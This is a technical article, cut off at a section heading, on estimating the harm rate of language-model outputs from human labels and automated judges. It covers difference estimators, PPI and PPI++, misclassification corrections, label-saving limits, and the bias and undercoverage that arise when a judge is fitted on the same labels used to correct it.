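# Estimating harm rates with an automated judge fitted on the same human labels: cross-fitting, debiasing and red-team evaluation sets

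## Harm rates, human labels and automated judges

A harm rate is the share of a language model's outputs, in a stated population, that meet a stated definition of harm. Developers report harm rates when they release a model, compare two versions of it, or test it against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In jailbreak testing, the harm rate is usually called the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful.

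Estimating a harm rate requires deciding whether each output meets the definition of harm. Human labels are the reference for that decision, but human labelling is slow and expensive, so most developers use a judge, a model or classifier that scores an output as harmful or not, for most of the work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. To score outputs, 39 of the papers used safety classifiers, 35 used prompted language models, and only 13 used human annotation. Many papers combined methods.

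Automated judges make mistakes, and a developer needs human labels to find out how many. Developers often use the same labels to fit the judge, which can bias the reported harm rate and make it look more precise than it is. Survey statisticians and econometricians have long worked on similar problems. One of their remedies is cross-fitting, in which the developer splits the labels into folds and scores each fold with a judge fitted on the other folds.

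### Twenty thousand outputs and five hundred labels

Suppose a developer draws 20,500 responses at random from a month of conversations in which users raised a sensitive topic. Human labellers read a random 500 of them and find 30 harmful. An automated judge scores all 20,500 and flags 1,480 of the 20,000 without human labels, or 7.4%. The developer wants a single estimate of the harm rate and an accurate statement of its uncertainty.

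The main reason to use an automated judge is that human labeling takes so long. At two minutes a response, the 500 labels take about 17 hours and the remaining 20,000 would take 667. The developer would have to repeat this work for every new version of the model. When the labels require a psychiatrist or a weapons specialist, the developer is unlikely to pay for that many hours.

Y is the human label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge's score is f, which in this example is also 1 or 0, though many judges return a number in between. The labelled set has n = 500 outputs, and another N = 20,000 outputs have no label. The harm rate θ is the average of Y over the whole population the outputs came from. Treating Y as the truth is a convention, so θ is the rate at which these labellers, under these instructions, would call outputs harmful.

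For now, let the judge be one that its makers finished before any of the 500 labels existed. On the labelled set it compares with the humans like this:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Human: harmless | 10 | 460 | 470 |
| Total | 36 | 464 | 500 |

The 10 harmless responses the judge flagged are false positives, and the 4 harmful ones it passed are false negatives. Humans labelled 470 responses harmless and 30 harmful, so the false-positive rate is 10 out of 470, or 2.1%, and the false-negative rate is 4 out of 30, or 13.3%.

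Papers use different denominators for a judge's error rates. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio-language models, checks its judge against 500 human labels and reports 43 false positives and 3 false negatives. It gives the false-negative rate as 3 out of 500. Measured against the 186 responses that humans called unsafe, that rate is 1.6%, which is still low, while the false-positive rate is 13.7% (43 of the other 314). The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) errs more often in the opposite direction, with 2.3% false positives and 23.6% false negatives.

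### Bias, variance and coverage

The simplest estimate uses only the human labels. Thirty of 500 responses were harmful, so the estimated harm rate is 6.0%. Another random sample of 500 would have given a slightly different figure, and the variance measures how much the estimate would vary across such samples. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is in the same units as the estimate. Here the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or about 1.06 percentage points.

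A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, across repeated samples, it should contain the true value 95% of the time. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 3.9% to 8.1%. That range is too wide for a developer to show that the new version lowered the harm rate from 7% to 6%.

This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed population and one output's label gives no extra information about the next one's. Random sampling from a large body of traffic comes close to this.

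The judge's estimate of 7.4%, taken alone, has a standard error of only 0.19 points because it uses 20,000 scores. The same calculation as before gives an interval of 7.0% to 7.8%. This is less than a fifth as wide as the human interval but much less trustworthy, because it accounts only for sampling variation and not for the judge's mistakes. Bias is the difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value, and more data does not reduce it. On the labelled set, the judge makes 10 false positives and 4 false negatives, so its rate is 1.2 points too high.

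A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value. If θ is 6% and the judge has the error rates in the table, its flagged share will be about 7.2%. A nominal 95% interval of plus or minus 0.36 points around that share will almost never include 6%, so its real coverage is about zero. This also happens in practice. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports 0% coverage for naive intervals around judge-based scores. Coverage rose to about 95% with a bias correction and a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many resampled copies of the data.

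The direction of the bias depends on the harm rate itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work this out for judges of correct and incorrect answers, and the algebra carries over to harm. The judge's expected flagged share is

E[f] = θ × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

The expected raw share equals θ only when θ is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which is 13.8% for the judge in the example. The raw share overstates harm when θ is below that value and understates it when θ is above.

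False positives therefore distort the estimated harm rate most when harm is rare. If only one response in a thousand were harmful, the same judge would flag about 2.2% of all responses, about 22 times the true rate, and almost every flag would be false.

A judge's overall harm rate can also be roughly right because its misses and false alarms cancel out. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one attack. Their human annotator counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. One of the evaluators, OpenAI's moderation classifier, missed 35 of those but flagged 45 other responses, for a total of 58, or 5.6%. The errors balance differently for each model. The classifier gives 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, while the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%. Agreement on an overall rate is therefore weak evidence that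 a judge will do well on any other set of outputs.

### How a judge learns from labels

The most obvious way to fit a judge to human labels is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training a model on labelled outputs so that its verdicts move closer to the labellers'. Few-shot prompting takes fewer resources, because the developer only adds a handful of labelled outputs to the judge's prompt as examples. Prompt revision takes fewer still and is probably the easiest to forget. Someone reads the cases where the judge and the humans disagreed, then rewrites the judge's instructions. The labels shape the judge even though no training takes place. They also shape it when the developer tries several judges and keeps the one that agrees best with the humans.

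Labels can also enter after the judge has produced its score. Where f is a grade, say from 1 to 5, the developer must choose a threshold for counting an output as harmful, and the natural way is to pick the one that best fits the labels. Although the threshold is a single number, it can greatly change the estimated rate. For one of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested, the same judgments gave an attack success rate of 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only the top grade did. For another judge, which graded from 0 to 10, the rate changed little, from 5.6% to 6.2%, because the grades were concentrated at the two ends of the scale.

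A calibration curve is the more flexible version of this. The developer leaves the judge fixed and uses the labels to fit a function from its score to the expected human verdict. A score of 0.8 might then mean a 55% chance of harm. The function may be a straight line (affine calibration) or any curve that never decreases (isotonic calibration).

The error in an estimated rate depends on which quantity the calibration curve is fitted to. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of judges for occupational tasks rather than harm, compared several calibrations on two targets, the mean rating and the share of outputs rated 7 or higher. With raw scores, the share was off by a median of 24.0 percentage points. Affine and isotonic calibration of the ratings nearly eliminated the error in the mean but left the share off by 11.6 and 10.7 points. Of the calibrations that used the judge, only a curve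 fitted directly to the yes-or-no outcome brought the median error in the share to zero, and a constant that ignored the judge did the same. Getting the average right on labelled data is easy and does not show that the judge contributed anything.

### Two published figures

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous requests, with and without jailbreaks. An ensemble of language-model judges rated 11.08% of responses unsafe without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them.

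The ensemble is based on 859 human-labelled responses. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, and a single reviewer labelled each of the rest. Maple and colleagues report using the labels to compare candidate evaluators, look for ambiguities in the annotation standard, refine the attack configurations and select the ensemble. They then give its error rates as 16.4% false negatives and 37.9% false positives, the best balance among the candidates.

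They describe the evaluator without mentioning a held-out split, in which some labels are used to choose the judge and others to measure its errors. If the same 859 labels were used for both, the published error rates are probably somewhat too low. The size of this bias depends on how many candidate judges were compared and how close their results were.

On the labelled responses, the judge flagged 37.9% of harmless responses and 83.6% of harmful ones. A judge with those rates must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but the headline figures on the benchmark were 11.08% and 18.65%. The rates measured on the labelled responses therefore cannot hold on the benchmark responses, and a developer who used them to correct the headline figures would get a harm rate below zero. Part of the explanation may be that the labelled responses came from 15 seed prompts and 12 systems, a different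 mix from the final test.

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise point estimates, and they withhold each system's results by type of hazard, partly because any margin of error they could compute would reflect sampling variation but not the evaluator's mistakes. They rely instead on grades relative to a reference system, which should offset errors common to all systems, though they concede that the errors may differ between systems.

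The other case comes from a deployed product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80% across several mental-health domains. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, automated evaluations scored the new model 92% compliant and its predecessor 27%. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Because they used a different baseline, their figures can't be used to check the automated ones.

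OpenAI says its clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated model outputs, and advised on the approach. Its announcement does not say whether their ratings were also used to build or tune the automated graders, or to correct the graders' output, so a reader cannot tell whether double use occurred.

The company says it selected the test conversations adversarially, for their likelihood of drawing out bad responses, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that forecasts from a uniform sample of real traffic gave better rate estimates than forecasts from curated challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content.

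### What a correction needs

The standard correction takes the mean of human label minus judge score over the labelled set and adds it to the judge's average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the result is unbiased at any sample size if the test and calibration samples are independent and the judge has the same error rates in both. The judge in the running example meets these conditions because its makers finished it before the labels came in and the developer picked the 500 responses at random.

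The guarantee no longer holds if either fact changes. A judge tuned on the 500 labels will tend to agree with them more often than it would with 500 new ones, so an error rate estimated from those labels will tend to be too low. Does cross-fitting remove the bias from using the same labels to tune the judge and estimate its errors, and does it restore the interval's coverage?

Red-teamers write attacks that are meant to succeed, reuse whatever worked, and may send mainly the outputs that already look harmful for labelling. What can a developer still estimate from outputs collected this way, and for which population?

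## Correcting a judge that was fixed before the labels were collected

On the 500 labelled responses, the judge's harm rate is 1.2 points higher than the labellers'. The obvious repair is to take 1.2 points off its rate on the pool, the 20,000 responses that it scored and nobody labelled. That turns 7.4% into 6.2%. In symbols,

θ̂ = (average of f over the pool) + (average of Y − f over the labelled set).

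The correction term is the average of Y − f. It is negative here because the judge makes more false alarms than misses, and it would be positive if misses were more common.

### Why a bad judge does not bias the estimate

Over repeated samples, the pool average has an expected value of E[f], the share of the whole population that this judge would flag, and the correction term has an expected value of E[Y] − E[f]. Adding them cancels E[f] and leaves E[Y], which is the harm rate θ, however accurate or inaccurate the judge is. For example, a judge that flagged every response would have a rate of 100% on the pool and a correction term of 6% − 100% = −94%, so the estimate would be 6%, the same as the estimate from the human labels alone.

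The argument does need the labelled set and the pool to come from the same population, and f to be the same fixed function on both. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "fixed" as chosen without reference to either sample, and gives a pretrained language model as the leading example. For a harm judge, the prompt, any examples in it and the threshold must be fixed, as well as the model's weights. A developer can break this condition without noticing, because providers often update language models unannounced, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. If the labelled set went through the judge in March and the pool in May, the developer may have used two different judges, in which case the two E[f] terms no longer cancel.

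The judge's accuracy matters for the width of the interval. The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With yes-or-no labels and verdicts, Y − f is 0 where the judge and the labellers agree, −1 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. Its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average error, or 14/500 − 0.012² = 0.0279. Dividing this by 500 gives the labelled sample's contribution to the variance of the estimate, and the pool contributes only about 6% of the total. The standard error is 0.77 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for the human labels alone, and the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 7.7%.

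Some versions of the formula average the judge's scores over all 20,500 responses, including the labelled ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that this leaves the estimate unbiased and hardly changes its variance when the labelled responses are a random subset.

The standard error depends slightly on which harm rate the developer wants. If the developer wants the rate among only the 20,500 responses collected, the only source of chance is which 500 went to the labellers. Lee and Kim (2026) prove in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* that the correction is unbiased for this target too. Mozer's variance formula for this case gives a standard error of 0.74 points, compared with the 0.77 points needed for a claim about the whole month's traffic.

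### A formula from 1976

Survey statisticians have used this estimator for fifty years. They often have some information on everyone in a population, such as a register, but can afford to interview only a sample. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator, which averages a prediction over the whole population and adds the average prediction error in the sample. Mozer shows that it is identical to the modern formula. Särndal and his co-authors also developed the generalized regression estimator, which first multiplies the prediction by a regression coefficient estimated from the sample.

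Statisticians who study missing data reached the same place by weighting. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) weighted each sampled unit by one over its chance of selection. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) combined such weights with a prediction. Take M collected outputs, let R be 1 for an output that humans labelled and 0 otherwise, and let π be its labelling probability, the chance that it went to a labeller. The estimator is then

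θ̂ = (1/M) × Σ [ f + (R/π)(Y − f) ].

In the example, π is 500/20,500 for every response, so each judge error the labellers find stands for 41 responses. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows that with equal probabilities, the formula reduces to the judge's average over all collected responses plus the correction term. The weighted form is needed when some responses were more likely to be labelled than others.

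Machine-learning researchers mostly call the method prediction-powered inference (PPI), the name Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-workers gave it in 2023. They treated the predictor as a black box and extended the correction to quantities such as regression coefficients and quantiles. A harm rate is a plain average, so a developer estimating one doesn't need those extensions and can take variance formulas and rules for allocating a labelling budget from the survey literature.

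### A safer model and a less useful judge

Suppose the developer now tests the next version of the model. The judge is the same, the 20,500 responses are new, and a random 500 of them again go to the labellers. The judge flags 1,300 of the 20,000 responses in the pool, or 6.5%. The labelled set looks like this:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
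| Human: harmless | 14 | 466 | 480 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

The judge flagged 6% of the labelled responses and the humans 4%, so the correction term is −2 points and the estimate is 6.5% − 2% = 4.5%. Its standard error is 0.86 points. The human labels alone, 20 of which are harmful, give 4.0% with a standard error of 0.88 points. Scoring 20,000 more responses with the judge therefore reduced the standard error by about 2%.

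If the developer had skipped the new labels and reused the old correction of −1.2 points, the new version's estimated harm rate would have been 5.3%, an improvement of 0.9 points over the old version. That is the difference between the judge's two raw rates, because a shared correction cancels in the subtraction. Mozer derives the resulting bias for treatment effects in experiments, and the algebra is the same for two model versions. The bias equals the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups, and extra labels do not shrink it. Correcting each version separately gives an estimated improvement of 1.7 points, but the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true difference could still be zero.

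The judge helped a lot with the old version and little with the new one because its disagreements with the labellers were far fewer than the harmful responses in the old version, but almost as many in the new one. When harm is uncommon, the variance of the human labels is close to the share of harmful outputs, and the variance of Y − f is close to the share of disagreements, so comparing the two counts shows roughly how much the judge helps. The old version had 14 disagreements and 30 harmful responses, and the new one had 18 and 20. A judge that never flagged anything would disagree with the labellers on exactly the 20 harmful responses in the new version, and correcting it would give the same estimate as ignoring it.

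The judge's error rates may not have changed. Its measured false positive rate rose from 2.1% to 2.9% and its false negative rate from 13.3% to 20%, and increases that size could easily be due to chance. But a safer model produces fewer harmful responses for the judge to catch and slightly more harmless ones for it to flag by mistake.

Song and colleagues derive a sharper rule by comparing variances. With few labels and a large pool, the corrected estimate has lower variance than using the labels alone only if the covariance of Y and f is more than half the variance of f. For a yes-or-no judge, flagged responses must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones. In the new table, 53.3% of flagged responses and 0.9% of unflagged ones were harmful, a gap of 52.5 points that barely meets this condition.

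### Giving the judge less weight

Plain PPI takes the judge's scores at full value even when half of its flags are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues list this as one of the method's two main limitations, since with a poor predictor the interval can be wider than one from the labels alone. Their remedy, PPI++, puts a weight λ on the judge:

θ̂ = (average of Y over the labelled set) + λ × (average of f over the pool − average of f over the labelled set).

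With λ = 1 this is the ordinary correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of f have the same expected value. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)].

Apart from the factor 1 + n/N, this is the slope from regressing the human label on the judge's score, so PPI++ is essentially the generalized regression estimator.

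For a yes-or-no judge, the slope is the difference in harm rate between flagged and unflagged responses, which is 52.5 points. Dividing 0.525 by 1.025 gives a weight of about 0.51. The judge flagged 6.5% of the pool but 6.0% of the labelled set, which suggests that the labelled set contains, by chance, slightly too little harm. PPI++ adds about half of that 0.5-point difference to the human rate of 4.0%, for an estimate of 4.3%. Counting each flagged response in the pool as 53.3% of a harmful one and each unflagged response as 0.9% also gives 4.3%.

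The standard error falls to 0.68 points, and the interval runs from 2.9% to 5.6%. Getting the same standard error from human labels alone would take 826 labelled responses, so the judge saves 326 labels, or about 11 hours of reading.

The weight of 0.51 is estimated from the same 500 labels used for the correction, and the corrected estimate is exactly unbiased only if the weight is chosen independently of those labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage still approaches the intended level as the samples grow. Estimating one weight from 500 labels has little effect, though the normal approximation is rough anyway because it depends on 20 harmful responses.

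The judge's value depends heavily on how common harm is. In the table below, only the true harm rate varies. The judge's error rates stay at 2.9% and 20%, with 500 labels and a pool of 20,000. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| True harm rate | Share of flags that are correct | Standard error, labels only | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, PPI++ | Labels needed to match PPI++ without a judge |
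|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 596 |
| 4% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 826 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,110 |
| 20% | 87% | 1.79 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1,314 |

At a harm rate of 1%, the full correction nearly doubles the standard error, and even the best weight saves fewer than a hundred labels. The same judge helps far more on a test where 20% of the outputs are harmful.

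### Correcting through the error rates

There is an older correction that starts from the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. Those rates and θ together determine the expected flagged share E[f], and solving that equation for θ gives

θ̂ = (flagged share of the pool − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this misclassification correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues adapted it to language-model judges and derived intervals that account for uncertainty in both error rates. For the new model version, the corrected harm rate is (0.065 − 0.0292) / (1 − 0.0292 − 0.2000), or about 4.6%.

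The estimate is close to the others but less precise. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, its standard error is about 1.12 points, compared with 0.88 from ignoring the judge. The error is larger because the false-negative rate is estimated from only 20 harmful responses and because dividing by 0.77 magnifies the errors in the numerator.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this ordering holds generally. In large samples, the misclassification correction's variance is at least as large as plain PPI's, and the two are equal only if the judge is perfect. With yes-or-no labels and verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance that large-sample theory allows, as does a maximum-likelihood fit of the harm rate and both error rates together.

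The differences can be large. In simulations with 2,000 outputs, the intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time on each kind of output, the misclassification intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The same study also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. It took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide on average with the efficient methods, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with the misclassification correction. The misclassification intervals contained the true value every time, but even at 76 points wide they barely narrow down the win rate.

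Lee and colleagues also give a condition for their correction to beat human labels alone, given an unlimited pool. If the judge has equal error rates on both kinds of output, it must be right at least 85% of the time to meet the condition at any harm rate. A judge that is right 95% of the time meets it only when the harm rate is above about 6%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

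Lee and colleagues defend their correction on the grounds that it still works when the harm rate differs between the labelled set and the pool, whereas PPI does not. Their own advice for shortening the interval can create such a difference. They recommend labelling more of whichever kind of output contributes more uncertainty, and when harm is rare, this means finding extra harmful outputs to label.

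Suppose the developer had assembled a labelled set with 100 harmful responses and 400 harmless ones, and the judge's error rates were unchanged. The judge would flag about 18.3% of that set and the humans would label 20% of it harmful, so the correction term would be about +1.7 points. Plain PPI would raise the pool's 6.5% to 8.2%. PPI++ would do worse, at about 10.5%, because it starts from the labelled set's 20%. The misclassification correction would still give about 4.6%.

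This robustness depends on the error rates being the same in the labelled set and the pool, which is a strong assumption for harm. Extra harmful examples are likely to be blatant, because those are the easiest to find, and a judge will miss a smaller share of them than of the borderline cases in ordinary traffic. The MLCommons ensemble's measured error rates, for example, could not have held on its benchmark responses. A developer who can label a random sample of the pool should do so and use PPI++. Without random labels, the misclassification correction may be the better choice, but only with some evidence that the error rates carry over to the pool.

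### How many labels a judge can save

Perhaps a cleverer estimator could get more out of the same judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no scores it could not. They consider every unbiased estimator that uses n pairs of human and judge scores and N further judge scores, all drawn at random, without modelling what is in the outputs. None has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most

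1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human label and the judge's verdict. For the new model version ρ² is about 0.40 and the ceiling is 1.68, so the 500 labels can never be worth more than 840. A pool of 20,000 already makes them worth 826. Scoring a million more responses would add the equivalent of 14 labels.

Dorner and colleagues then show that the ceiling is at most two whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In a safety test, success means a harmless response, so the condition holds when the judge disagrees with the labellers at least as often as the model produces harm. No correction can then save more than half the labels. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises to 2/ε. This is 2.2 for the new version, with 18 disagreements and 20 harmful responses, and 4.3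 for the old version, with 14 and 30, although the old version's actual correlation allows only 2.5.

This limit is severe when harm is rare. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a judge must agree with the labellers on more than 99.9% of responses to reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A better judge raises the possible saving, but the possible saving shrinks as the model becomes safer.

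A judge can have high agreement with the labellers without reducing the number of human labels needed. A judge that flagged 4% of the new version's responses at random would agree with the labellers about 92% of the time and would have the right overall rate. But its correlation with the labels would be zero, so it would not improve the estimate. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. A developer deciding whether to use a judge should look at ρ², which takes one line of code to compute from the labelled set.

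Most of the gains that researchers have measured are equivalent to less than doubling the number of labels. Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. They found that the most the correction could gain was more than a doubling only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. They also report that earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation rarely raised the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. A 2018 forerunner by Chaganty, Mussman and Liang, which applied essentially the same correction to automatic text-quality scores, gained about 10%. Chernozhukov and colleagues used a language model to predict the outcomes of people in a cash-transfer trial and labelled 10% of each group. Across fourteen outcomes, the corrected predictions cut the variance by 8.5%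 to 42.7%, equivalent to having 1.1 to 1.7 times as many labels.

The factor of two doesn't necessarily hold for harm judges, however, because it depends on the assumption that judging is about as hard as the task. That assumption is natural for multiple-choice questions, where the judge has to know the answer. Recognising a harmful response is probably easier than never producing one under pressure, and Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings in labels are possible where judging is easier or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. A judge's usefulness for estimating a harm rate depends on how its errors compare with the amount of harm, so the same judge can be easily accurate enough for a model that often misbehaves but not for one that rarely does.

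Better sampling is another way around the limit, because the proof assumes that every output is equally likely to be labelled. Mozer recommends Neyman's 1934 allocation rule, which assigns more labels to the groups where the judge's errors vary most. In the example, that means labelling a larger share of the flagged responses, about half of which are false alarms, and weighting the results to compensate. But when Dorner and colleagues tried PPI within separate groups of questions, it rarely more than doubled efficiency compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

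A judge can also return a probability instead of a verdict. This consistently improved the savings in the MMLU experiments, though they stayed below a factor of two for the strongest model tested. For graded scores, a single weight λ may not be enough, because the chance of harm may not rise linearly with the score. In simulations with a three-level score and a continuous outcome, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that fitting a flexible curve from score to expected outcome gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship was nonlinear. Fitting such a curve or training a specialised harm judge requires human labels, and a developer's only labels are often the 500 meant for the correction.

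## What goes wrong when the judge has learned from the same labels

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the judge on the 500 labels from the new model version and computes the correction term from the same labels. The formula is the same, but the judge is no longer fixed. The fitted judge, written f̂, depends on the labelled outputs, so its average score on them can differ systematically from its average score on outputs it wasn't fitted on.

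### Where the bias comes from

The corrected estimate is the judge's average on the pool, plus the average human label, minus the judge's average on the labelled set. The pool played no part in the fitting, so the judge's average there has the expected value of f̂ on a fresh output. The human labels average θ in expectation, because the labelled set is a random sample. Subtracting θ from the whole leaves

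bias = E[f̂ on fresh outputs] − E[f̂ on the outputs it learned from].

The expectations are over repeated draws of the labelled set, with the judge refitted each time. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an exact decomposition of the difference between the fitted judge's estimate and that of any fixed judge, which leads to the same result. The only part of the difference that does not average to zero is the gap between the labelled set and the population.

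The estimate is biased only if the judge's average score differs between fresh outputs and the outputs whose labels it learned from. As with a fixed judge, mistakes on fresh outputs do not by themselves cause bias.

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a predictor that interpolates, meaning it reproduces every label it learned from. Its residuals (human label minus judge score) on the labelled set are all zero, so the correction term is zero too, and the estimate is the judge's raw average on the pool. Suppose fine-tuning makes the developer's judge interpolate but leaves its performance elsewhere unchanged, so that it still flags 6.5% of the pool. Before fine-tuning, the correction term lowered the estimated harm rate by 2 percentage points, to 4.5%. After fine-tuning, the estimate is 6.5%.

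The reported uncertainty also shrinks. Residuals that are all zero have no variance, so the only source of error left in the formula is the sampling of the pool. The standard error is then 0.17 points, and the 95% interval is 6.2% to 6.8%. This does not overlap the interval of 2.9% to 5.6% that PPI++ gave with the original judge and the same labels, around an estimate of 4.3%.

The bias can also go the other way. A judge that memorises the 20 harmful responses in the labelled set and calls everything else harmless would flag 4% of the labelled set and none of the pool. The developer would then report a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. If the judge instead memorised the labels and flagged every response outside the labelled set, the reported rate would be 100%.

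Real judges fall between these extremes, and the direction of their bias probably depends on how the developer trained them, so adding a safety margin in one direction doesn't fix the problem. If only 4% of the training examples are harmful, a judge may learn to label anything unfamiliar as harmless, which biases the estimate downwards. If the developer repeats the harmful examples to balance the training data, the judge may instead flag too many new outputs as harmful.

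PPI++ does not help much either. It is meant to give a poor judge less weight, but it estimates the weight from the labelled set, where the interpolating judge looks perfect. The slope is 1, so the weight is 1/1.025, or about 0.98, and the estimate is 6.4%. The squared correlation ρ² is also 1, which would suggest that the judge could save an unlimited number of labels.

### Intervals that are too narrow around an unbiased estimate

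Using the same labels to fit the judge and to correct it can make the confidence interval far too narrow without biasing the estimate. Suppose a judge reproduces the 500 labels and scores every other output 0.04, the share of the labels that are harmful. Its pool average is 4.0% and its correction term is zero, so the estimate is 4.0%, the same as from the human labels alone. That estimate is unbiased and its true standard error is 0.88 points, but the formula gives a standard error of zero because neither the pool scores nor the residuals vary.

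The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, whose standard form applies to averages of independent terms. When the judge has learned from all the labels, every residual depends on that judge, so the residuals depend on one another. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) makes this point about any model trained and evaluated on the same sample.

Lee and Kim measured the effect in simulations where they knew the true mean. They drew populations of 500, labelled 50 members of each, fitted a flexible curve to those 50 labels, and reused the same labels for the correction. Over 10,000 repetitions, the bias was close to zero in both designs, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean only 58% of the time in one and 42% in the other.

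In the second design, the labels alone gave a typical error of 0.23 and intervals 0.88 wide on average. Using the fitted curve more than doubled the typical error, to 0.52, but narrowed the intervals to 0.53, so someone who saw only the intervals would conclude that the predictions had helped.

More labels reduced the problem, but a larger population made it worse. With 200 labels, coverage was 93% and 90% in populations of 500, but 87% and 79% in populations of 2,000. Using the labels twice understates only part of the standard error. A larger pool shrinks the other part, so the understated part matters more. The developer in the running example has 40 pool outputs for every label.

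We can work out the effect by hand when the judge is a least-squares linear regression of the human label on an intercept and p = 100 features, which might be numbers from a language model's internal representation of the response. Because the regression includes an intercept, its fitted residuals sum to zero, so the correction term is zero and the estimate is the average fitted score on the pool. If the features are normally distributed, the true relationship is linear with constant noise variance σ², and the pool is very large, the estimate is unbiased, but its reported standard error is wrong for two reasons.

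The regression uses up 101 degrees of freedom, so the squared residuals sum to (n − p − 1)σ² on average, instead of nσ². The reported variance is therefore about

(399/500) × σ²/n = 0.80 × σ²/n.

The estimate also varies more than it would with a fixed judge, because another 500 labels would have produced different coefficients. Its true variance is

[(n − 2)/(n − p − 2)] × σ²/n = (498/398) × σ²/n = 1.25 × σ²/n.

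The reported variance is 64% of the true variance, and the reported standard error is 80% of the true one. An interval of 1.96 reported standard errors is only 1.57 true standard errors either side, which covers the harm rate 88% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of about 1 − p/n. The same calculation for other numbers of features gives:

| Features, with 500 labels | Reported standard error as a share of the true one | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
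|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 50 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 80% | 88% |
| 250 | 50% | 67% |
| 400 | 20% | 30% |

Yes-or-no labels do not have constant noise, so these figures are only approximate for a harm judge. Lee and Kim derive a correction for both errors. It divides the squared residuals by n minus the effective number of parameters and accounts separately for the variation in the fit. In their simulations, it raised coverage to about 91% with 50 labels and 94% with 100. But it requires a formula for how each label affects each score, which is available for regressions of this kind but not for a fine-tuned language model.

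### The misclassification correction has the same problem

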